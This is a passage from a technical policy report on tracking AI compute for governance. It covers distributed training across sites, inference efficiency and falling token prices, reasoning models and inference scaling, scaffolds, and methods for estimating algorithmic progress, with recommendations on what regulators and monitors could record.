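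These readings are compatible because they concern different controls. DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that limiting link speed didn't work, but weak evidence about limits on the number or speed of chips, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023. To judge those limits, a monitor would need to know how many chips DeepSeek had in total and which experiments it gave up for lack of them.

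### Training with few exchanges

DeepSeek's engineers reduced traffic inside one cluster. DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2023, reduces it between clusters, by letting each site train alone for a while:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters and trains on its own text for a fixed number of steps.
2. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones.
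3. The sites average these differences.
4. A second optimiser applies the average to the old parameters. It uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous changes and gives better models than simple averaging.
5. Every site continues from the result.

With M sites, the update in step 3 is:

average difference = (1/M) × sum over sites of (old parameters − that site's new parameters)

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from ordinary training. But Epoch AI reports that the method works with only a small loss in performance, even when the sites go up to 500 steps between exchanges.

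For the 100-billion-parameter model, each site sends 200 gigabytes and receives 200. At 12.5 gigabytes per second, that takes 32 seconds if one transfer follows the other. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a site that exchanged data after every step would spend 76% of its time waiting. Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the average wait to 0.06 seconds per step, or 0.6% of the time.

This saving lowers total traffic but not peak traffic, because the whole model still has to be sent at once. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) splits the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. It also sends each number in 4 bits. In the example, average traffic would fall to about 0.16 gigabits per second, which an ordinary office connection could carry.

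All the sites still had to keep pace with each other. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for slower sites, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. If a site fails, the others keep training.

The team tested this with simulated failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. Divided into eight independent groups, the simulated cluster spent 88% of its chip time on useful training, compared with 58% for an ordinary system that can carry on with fewer chips. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under those conditions averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for one trained in the ordinary way without failures. The company's announcement,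 *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), shows a wider gap in useful training time, 88% against 27%. The 27% matches the paper's figure for a weaker baseline, a system that can't carry on with fewer chips.

Douillard also reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran more than 20 times as fast as it would have with conventional methods on those links. In a simulation with eight data centres, the required bandwidth fell from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second. The groups can also use chips of different generations, so a monitor who watches only the newest chips could miss part of a run.

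Training across sites lowers model quality, though by an uncertain amount. Epoch AI cites earlier experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, or dividing it by 1.5. Extending that pattern to 10,000 participants would be equivalent to dividing it by 6. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss with eight groups at up to 9 billion parameters, but averages over a dozen tests may be too coarse to detect the effect of dividing compute by 1.5.

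Cutting the bits per number further will probably bring smaller savings than before. In simulations of a very small model, *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) found that 5 bits per number were enough, which triples the rate of updates compared with 16 bits. A theoretically perfect link could carry only 2.8 times more. For a 70-million-parameter language model, 1 bit was enough early in training, but Reddy did not test the later stages, where precision may matter more. Larger savings would have to come from exchanging updates less often or leaving out most of the numbers.

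### The largest distributed runs so far

Volunteers and small companies use similar methods over the public internet. The largest such run found to date, by compute, is Covenant-72B, which came out in March 2026. The table compares it with three others, using the rule of thumb to estimate FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
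| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Parameter counts are a poor way to rank these runs. Orion-100B has the most parameters, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, calls it the largest run of its kind, but it used less than 1% of Covenant-72B's compute. It was a test of the system, and its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped it after about two days to save money. The system ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data centre.

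Each participant in Covenant-72B's training had to hold a full copy of the model on eight B200s, which cost about $50 an hour according to Cruz. Pluralis-8B and Orion-100B were instead split by layers, so that each participant could hold just a small part of the model. Participants then had to exchange data constantly, and the developers had to compress it heavily, by a factor of 64 for Orion-100B.

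Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days with 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The system processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralised H100 cluster. No participant ever held the whole model, so a regulator would have had no single machine to inspect.

These runs are far from the frontier. Covenant-72B used about 5% of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 0.5% of California's 10^26. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that decentralised runs were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, and would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, which it doubted. Covenant-72B is no larger than the top of the range Epoch AI gave for 2025, which is some reason to think growth has already slowed.

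Training across sites could matter even without catching up with the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a training network of that size could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That would be twice the EU threshold, without a large data centre.

The biggest companies have different reasons to spread training out. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers, as a stress test, a 10-gigawatt run on a model with 72 trillion parameters. Ten 1-gigawatt sites would be easier to power than a single 10-gigawatt site. At 16 bits per parameter, each site would send and receive 144 terabytes in each exchange. Doing both in a minute would take about 38 terabits per second, far more than Google's four-region test needed. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling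 limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* that network suppliers were selling equipment for training across sites by November 2026.

### What to record

Orders for network equipment are most useful for finding companies that join their own sites with very fast links. A monitor should log purchases of long-distance optical equipment and leases of fibre between known AI data centres, along with each link's capacity and opening date. A large new link is good evidence that two sites can work as one, but the lack of a link is no longer evidence that they can't.

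The useful figures for memory and packaging are the number of memory stacks shipped each quarter, by generation and customer, and packaging capacity in chips per month. Few companies hold these figures, which would provide warning before the chips are finished. A register of chips should list memory size, memory speed and link speed as well as peak arithmetic speed, so that the regulator can recalculate a chip's importance if developers change how they use it.

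Traffic between sites is harder to interpret. The example's 0.16 gigabits per second could just as well be backups, so an outside observer would learn little from the volume. A company's own logs of what was sent are more informative. They should record the number of steps between exchanges, the bits per number and the share of numbers sent.

The same problem weakens proposals to control training by limiting links. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests fast links between chips within groups of, say, 128, and a connection from each group to everything else that is fast enough to send out text but too slow to join a large training run. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s running the 100-billion-parameter model would produce at most 256,000 tokens, or about 1 megabyte of text, per second.

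If the same chips trained the model with a million tokens per step and sent a 4-bit update every 500 steps, they would send about 8.5 megabytes per second on average. A limit between those two figures would work. But leaving out three-quarters of the values in each update, as some projects already try to do, would reduce the average to about 2 megabytes per second, so the limit would have to be strict and inspectors would have to revise it as methods improved.

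For distributed runs, a monitor should record FLOP, tokens, the number and type of participants, and performance relative to a centralised run. Much of this is public, because open projects publish dashboards to attract contributors, but those dashboards will not cover private runs across a company's own sites. Google announced the 12-billion-parameter run nearly two and a half years after DiLoCo was published, so a monitor who had started recording these figures in 2023 would have had time to follow the method as it grew.

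A rule that applies only to single sites would miss these runs. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on any cluster in one data centre with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a peak of at least 10^20 operations per second. Seven sites with 5,000 H100s each, joined by 5-gigabit-per-second links, would each have a twentieth of that peak at 16-bit precision. Together, at 40% utilisation, they would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, which is above California's threshold. California's law would cover the run because the threshold applies to the model's total compute, but the regulator would depend on the developer to report it. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason.

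Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. Sites that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is a few steps old, so they don't have to wait for each update. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, on attempts collected from more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that this network used four times as much compute as the machines that did the training, so an inspector who visited only the training site would have seen a fifth of the total.

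## Tracking how models are run

About four-fifths of the compute in the INTELLECT-2 training run went to generating text. Developers also run models for customers, and in both settings each token has become much cheaper to produce. Developers have also learned to use extra tokens to get better answers. A count of training FLOP doesn't include the effects of either change, except where a developer generates the text during training.

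### The KV cache

A language model answers in two phases. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which engineers call prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which they call decoding. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens, the software stores them in the KV cache, whose size depends on the model's design:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × dimensions per head × bytes per number

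For each token, the model stores one key and one value per head in every layer. Heads are attention calculations that run side by side within a layer. A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers, 64 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, and 2-byte numbers, so it would store 2.6 megabytes per token. A text of 32,768 tokens then needs 86 gigabytes, which is more than an H100's memory. In a server with eight H100s, the parameters take up 140 of the 640 gigabytes, which leaves room for five such texts.

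Letting attention heads share keys and values shrinks the cache. With 8 sets shared among the 64 heads, the same text takes 10.7 gigabytes, and the server has room for 46 texts of that length. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), 8,000 tokens take only 280 megabytes, or 35 kilobytes per token, when each number is stored in 1 byte. Compression roughly quadruples the arithmetic that attention needs during decoding, but chips usually have spare computing capacity then.

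### Serving more users from the same chips

Early serving software reserved one continuous stretch of memory for each request, because the answer's length was unpredictable. If it reserved space for 32,768 tokens and the request used 2,000, 94% of the space sat idle. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) introduced vLLM, a serving program that borrows a method from operating systems. It divides the cache into small blocks, assigns them as the text grows, and records their locations in a table. The blocks don't have to be next to each other, so they can fill gaps in fragmented memory, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. vLLM served 2 to 4 times as many requests as the best earlier systems, without changing the model's accuracy.

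The paper on paged memory came out in September 2023. By July 2024, *LLM Inference Serving* (2024) was describing the method as an industry norm, with support in three major serving programs. A monitor who read release notes would have had less than a year to notice it before nearly everyone used it.

Saving memory matters mainly because it allows larger batches. The system has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token it writes, but one read can serve many users in a batch. The table applies Epoch AI's simplified model to a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000.

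| Requests at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user | Arithmetic capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 11,400 | 1,140 | 2% |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 | 16% |
| 869 | 667,000 | 767 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 333 | 100% |

Up to about 870 requests, extra users add very little delay. Beyond that, arithmetic speed is the limit and everyone waits longer. Real racks are slower than these calculations suggest. When Epoch AI calibrated a version of the performance model on 111 tests of a closely related AI model, it found that chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. This lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

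Keeping a batch full takes care because answers differ in length. Suppose four requests need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. Software that waits for the whole batch to finish holds four places for 1,000 steps each but uses only 40% of that capacity. Continuous batching gives each place to a new request as soon as the previous answer ends. The software can also process new prompts, a step called prefill, while decoding waits for memory, because prefill mostly needs arithmetic.

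Speculative decoding speeds up token generation by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. If the draft model proposes four tokens and the main model accepts only the first two, the main model supplies the third itself, so one read of its parameters produces three tokens. Epoch AI puts the speedup at about threefold for decoding and 1.6- to 2-fold overall, because prefill gets no faster. The method stops helping once arithmetic limits the speed.

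Operators increasingly use separate machines for processing the prompt (prefill) and generating the response (decode), and send the KV cache from the first to the second. This lets them tailor each machine to its phase and get more output from the same chips. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a platform with a different processor for each phase.

Agents complicate this further because they reread a long and mostly unchanged history at every step. SemiAnalysis describes systems that send each conversation to a machine already holding its cache, and move caches to slower memory or disks when the fast memory fills up. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, expect inference for agents to become the dominant workload in AI data centres, so these methods probably matter more now than the speed of a single short answer.

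### How fast prices have fallen

Token prices are easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks list prices regardless of model quality. Epoch AI earlier tracked the price per token of models that reach a fixed score on six benchmarks. That measure doesn't count how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use a lot.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies token prices by the number of tokens each model needed for a whole benchmark. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) does the same for a widely used index of several tests, but counts only output tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a smaller comparison. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used 5 million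 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

| What the estimate tracks | Source | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median list price per token, early 2023 to early 2026 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | About 4-fold |
| Price per token at a fixed score | Epoch AI | 9- to 900-fold |
| Cost of a benchmark run at a fixed score | Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold |
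| Cost of scoring 27% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI | About 5-fold |
| Cost of running an index of tests at a fixed score | Ruiloba Portilla | 73-fold (median) |

The last figure is fragile. It changes to 27-fold if we leave out one score level, where the expensive o1 was the first model to qualify, and weight the others by precision. Different starting points probably explain much of the remaining gap, because the first model to reach a new level tends to be very expensive and costs fall fastest soon afterwards. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest score range and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

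The best general estimate is that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, because it counts tokens and draws on far more models than the earlier work. It is still rough. The 90% interval for GPQA-Diamond runs from 2.4 to 11.5, and the data on software repairs is so thin that prices there may not have fallen at all. A more recent Epoch AI report, summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, concludes that prices at fixed performance are dropping faster for AI than for any earlier transformative technology.

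Prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. To exclude those effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which anyone can host, and divided the price decline by the decline in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include data and distillation. This figure counts only models that were among the best value when they appeared. Across all open models, the same calculation for GPQA-Diamond shows no decline. A monitor can therefore use the threefold figure to estimate how fast best practice improves, but it overstates what a typical developer achieves.

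### Cheaper text speeds up training

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts, and the software that serves models to users also generates these attempts. If a developer spends 80% of a run's time generating attempts and 20% learning from them, doubling the speed of generation makes the whole run 1.67 times as fast. If the developer uses the time saved to train further, the run's total FLOP rises by two-thirds on the same chips.

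Post-training now uses a large amount of compute. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it built Grok 4. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) estimates the post-training compute at roughly 10^26 FLOP.

Generation also makes estimates based on chip counts less accurate. The rack in the earlier table uses 16% of its arithmetic capacity when it handles 100 requests at once. An observer who assumed the 40% typical of pretraining would overestimate the FLOP in the generation part of the run by a factor of 2.5. The observer could instead underestimate it if the rack handled many more requests at once, so they need to know how a company divides chip time between generating and learning.

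Not all costs are falling. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because leading models are larger and reason for longer. They suggest that the cost of reinforcement learning changes similarly, since it also requires long attempts at hard tasks. Developers would then spend most of the savings from cheaper tokens on longer attempts.

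### Reasoning models

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering, which let it break a problem into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach. A user can also apply more compute by running many attempts in parallel and choosing among them. Earlier models gained little from extra tokens, which is partly why reasoning models did not arrive sooner.

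OpenAI's launch chart showed scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with both inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI estimates from the chart that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The chart had few points and no numbers on its compute axes, so these figures are only a rough guide to later models.

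Ruiloba Portilla cites a tenfold compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models on GPQA, AIME-style problems and another mathematics test. This means a model without reasoning would have needed ten times the training compute to score as well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of that growth. All three tests have answers that a program can check, and the gain may be much smaller for work such as writing or legal advice.

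The trend break is visible in Epoch AI's capability index, where the best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of that gap may exist because developers moved their effort to reasoning models.

Extra spending also explains part of the recent progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA-Diamond rose only about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test fixed. Cost made much less difference on AIME and on software repairs, possibly because reinforcement learning had improved those skills directly. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

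### Ord's two kinds of inference scaling

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, distinguishes inference that a company sells or uses after training from inference used to build the next model. The two affect training-compute thresholds differently.

Extra inference during deployment can improve the performance of a model that no threshold covers. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold.

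Replacing training compute with inference compute is most attractive to someone with few questions. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP spends 10^14 FLOP on an answer, and one trained with 10^24 FLOP needs 25 times as much to match it. The smaller model saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training but uses an extra 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, so it uses less compute overall until it has given about 3.8 billion answers. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach that number in weeks, but a group that wants a thousand answers about a weapon never would. Ord makes a similar point about stolen models, which lose value to anyone who would have to pay for large-scale inference but may become more dangerous in the hands of someone with a few hard tasks.

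Heavy inference in deployment also limits a new model's initial impact. If each answer needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. But inference doesn't need one huge data centre, and Ord expects chip export controls and the monitoring of large sites to become less effective as inference spreads across more locations.

Ord wants to keep thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. With current methods, the gains from using more tokens also level off. One possible fix is a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. This would catch more of the models the rule should cover but make it harder to apply. Ord also suggests designating models by tested capability,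 which the EU's law already allows and California's does not.

Counting training compute still mostly works when inference happens during training, because the FLOP spent generating training text are part of the training total. For example, if developers use reasoning models to write better pretraining data, pretraining can start growing again and compute thresholds work much as before.

A faster route would be to repeat a cycle:

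1. Let the model spend a lot of compute on each problem, so that it performs above its usual level.
2. Train the model to give those better answers directly.
3. Start again from the improved model.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way in 2017. It played 29 million games against itself and reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network still played at a professional level, with a rating of 3,055. The process is harder for language models because only some of their tasks have a clear winner. As of October 2025, Ord had seen no company make the full cycle work for them.

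If one did, the total would cross the EU's threshold, but the resulting duties apply only once the model goes on the EU market. A company could improve its best model substantially without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

### A reply from a MIRI fellow

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has proposed an international halt to developing superintelligence. Ord's argument is very important to this proposal because the team's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument against public benchmark data during a fellowship with the team. MIRI does not necessarily share the conclusions.

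Extra tokens brought diminishing returns in every half-year of data, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times more inference to compensate, but the token counts given for that comparison, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ only 14-fold. Both figures fall within an older estimate of 10- to 100-fold.

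For a thousandfold gap in training compute, those rates imply about 3,000 or 16,000 times more inference. Ord's figure of 10,000 lies between them, so he and Ruiloba Portilla nearly agree on the exchange rate. It remains unclear how far inference can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla argues that if the diminishing returns persist, each amount of training compute sets an upper limit on what extra tokens can add. This argument weakens Ord's example only slightly, and Ruiloba Portilla still wants thresholds to allow for a possible jump in capability from inference.

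The evidence supports such a limit for a single long answer on today's benchmarks. It is weaker for running thousands of attempts and filtering them, which the analysis leaves out. Measuring compute in tokens adds another error, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and needs fewer FLOP per token. An evader may therefore need less extra inference compute than these figures suggest to make up for a smaller training run. Models have also generally become able to use more tokens before their performance plateaus.

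How much extra inference helps a model also depends on the task. OpenAI released the open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b together, and the larger took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller, but on a test of customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that extra inference helps small models least on hard, long tasks. Those are probably the tasks that worry regulators most.

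Ruiloba Portilla takes the training cycle more seriously, because the conditions for it are in place. Tokens are getting cheaper, and models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. Both trends would also occur if companies only wanted to serve customers cheaply, so they are weak evidence that anyone is running the cycle.

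Epoch AI also disputes Ord's claim that heavy inference will impose a lasting cost. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that needs $50,000 of inference today will need $500 in two years. This makes Ord's point about fewer copies less reassuring, because the high price gives society a delay of only a few years. Monitors can also use the falling costs to look ahead. If costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, a model run on 100 times the normal budget shows roughly what an ordinary budget will buy in two to three years.

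### Scaffolds and other non-model gains

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from pretraining or standard post-training, and divide them into three kinds. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, and the rest at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Inference gain comes from spending more compute per answer. For example, a technique that repeatedly combines a model's own attempts brought Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, level with OpenAI's much stronger o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 also beat the generally better Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

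Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and in 2024 it became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code for a spying campaign. Building a good scaffold takes skill and some inference compute, but far less compute than a training run, and anyone can copy the design once it is public.

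Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, unpublished software flaws or a government test range. The evidence is thinnest for this kind of gain because the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance by the same amount as a 1,000-fold increase in pretraining compute would. That research shows how much unusual data can improve a particular skill, but it did not test a state's secret assets.

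Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add rules for the organisations and systems that use them. One objection is that the underlying model still limits what a system can do, and they concede that many of the best-known successes, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. But they argue that as cheap and open models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability, even if only a few companies have frontier models.

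Their examples show that gains are sometimes large, but they don't establish the typical size. The gains also depend on the model. Reinforcement learning made long reasoning worthwhile, and Goemans and colleagues expect that as models improve, simple scaffolds will add less and complex ones will add more.

Testing an old and a new model, each with and without a new scaffold, could separate the effects of the model and the scaffold. Suppose the old model scores 20% alone and 30% with the scaffold, while the new model scores 40% alone and 65% with it. The scaffold adds 10 points to the old model and 25 to the new one, so the gain from scaffolding depends on the model. A monitor who repeated such a test each year, with the best public scaffolds, would learn whether progress was shifting away from the models. The monitor could find candidate scaffolds on public leaderboards for agents, and a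 regulator could ask companies to rerun their own tests (including any attempt to find a model's full abilities) when a much better scaffold appears.

### What to record

The most useful price to track is the cost of completing a task, calculated from the number of input, output and cached tokens used and the price of each type. Cached tokens make up a large share of the cost when an agent works on software. Gundlach and colleagues had to recover old prices from the Internet Archive, where many pages failed to load. A monitor can avoid this by saving prices every month, with the provider and date. Prices for hosting open models are the best public guide to the cost of running a model, because competing hosts can't charge much more than they pay for chips.

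Tokens per task need their own column because they can move in the opposite direction from token prices. In the FrontierMath comparison, tokens per task fell almost ninefold while the price per token roughly tripled. Someone following only list prices would have thought this level of mathematics was becoming more expensive.

Chips used for inference are the hardest of these to observe. A chip count is a poor guide to their output, which depends heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI estimates that all the newest Nvidia chips in the world at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second from a Kimi-sized model with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. The choice of model matters just as much. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions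 on efficient open models.

Two newer measures would help track how models are run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, Epoch AI, 2026) rates chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and hardware, replays the work of real coding agents and reports how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Outsiders can often estimate a site's power, so they could use this figure to estimate how many agents the site could run.

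Only the companies know how their chips are used. A regulator should ask them to report how many chip-hours go to paying customers, their own staff and generating training text. Staff use may be growing fastest. According to Epoch AI, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. Cloud providers could also look for unusual surges in inference, but Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would stand out from ordinary heavy use, and privacy law limits what a provider may inspect.

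Test scores should be reported with the compute budget used to produce them. *The Inference Gap* warns that a safety test at one fixed budget goes out of date when users let the model reason for longer, and calls for tests that take the budget into account. Testing at 1, 10 and 100 times the normal budget would show whether scores are still rising or have levelled off. Running every task at all three budgets would take 111 times as much compute as the basic test. Running every task at the two lower budgets, but only a tenth of them at the highest, would take 21 times as much.

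As with the fixed training job, a monitor can keep the open model, type of chip and set of agent tasks the same, install the latest serving software every few months, and record tokens per second and cost per task. This test would miss private improvements, but a company whose prices fell much faster than the public software improved would be worth investigating.

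## Combining the gains into one estimate

The fixed training job, the crossed data experiment and the repeated serving test each give a monitor a separate number. A regulator needs one figure, the yearly compute efficiency gain, to judge how long a compute threshold will stay useful. An analyst can estimate it by adding up individual improvements or by inferring it from finished models. Most published estimates use the second method because adding up the improvements is unreliable.

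### Multiplying individual improvements

An analyst who builds the estimate from individual gains has to leave some of them out. Suppose a developer buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a company might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold software gain. But the extra operations already appear in the FLOP total of the next training run, so an analyst who also included the 1.5-fold gain would count them twice. Higher utilisation, FlashAttention and shorter number formats therefore belong in the estimate of training compute, not in the efficiency gain.

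Multiplying the remaining gains together can overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared a modern Transformer with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. They swapped single components for older versions, a test called an ablation, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the Transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

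Multiplying the separate gains from changes made to the Transformer since 2017 gives 3.55, but the measured combined gain was only 1.33, or 2.7 if read from individual training runs instead of fitted curves. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the parts of a modern design work well together, so one old part does more harm in it than in the old design.

A standard discount on the product wouldn't solve this. Counted in doublings, the joint gain was about two-thirds of the predicted gain for the whole change from the LSTM, but less than a quarter for the changes since 2017. In Patel and Han's experiment with data and model recipes, it was about 70%.

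### Following one capability level

The simplest way to use finished models is to choose a capability and watch the compute it requires:

1. Choose a level, such as a score of 30 on an index of benchmarks.
2. List the models that reached it, with their release dates and estimated training compute.
3. Keep each model that used less compute than every earlier one on the list.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against the date. Its slope gives the yearly fall.
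5. Repeat this for other levels and take an average.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability level fell, based on models released between 2023 and 2025. It used Epoch AI's compute estimates and an Artificial Analysis index that averages ten benchmarks. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average, with weights chosen by judgement, was about 60-fold.

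| Index score | Fall in training compute per year | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9-fold | 8 |
| 25 | 210-fold | 7 |
| 30 | 17-fold | 5 |
| 45 | 30,000-fold | 6 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 2 |

The figure for a score of 45 starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less, but methods had not improved that much in a week. The estimation method is fragile even without Grok 3, since it still gives a roughly 3,000-fold annual fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

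Image recognition had the same problem. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, about a threefold reduction a year. The compute needed for 88% accuracy halved every 0.67 months, about a 250,000-fold reduction a year.

Comparing pairs of models is a useful check. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took a tenth of the training compute and performed better. That works out to a gain in training efficiency of about 40-fold a year, but MIRI notes that the newer model costs more to use because it writes many more tokens. This offsets some of the saving in training. Epoch AI made a similar comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute, and found a gain of only 2- to 5-fold a year.

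### Fitting compute, capability and time together

The other method estimates how much capability extra compute buys and attributes the rest of the improvement to software, meaning algorithms and data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

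Here k measures what compute contributes and b measures the quality of the software. Comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share a training recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year of that improvement with compute alone would mean multiplying compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

The estimate depends heavily on k because k is in the exponent. Ho and colleagues had only three suitable model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Llama 2's k of 0.20 gives a fourfold gain a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 gives a 20-fold gain. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so software has to account for more of the improvement. The full range runs from 1- to 50-fold.

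They also estimated k from every model with a known amount of training compute. This estimate used much more data and gave gains of only 2.7- to 3.5-fold a year. But newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a line drawn through all of them attributes some of the software's effect to compute.

An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), fitted a similar kind of model to the pretraining loss of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI summarised the result as a halving of the required compute every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8× a year, and "3× a year" became the standard figure. This figure includes better data as well as better algorithms, but excludes post-training.

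### Why the estimates differ

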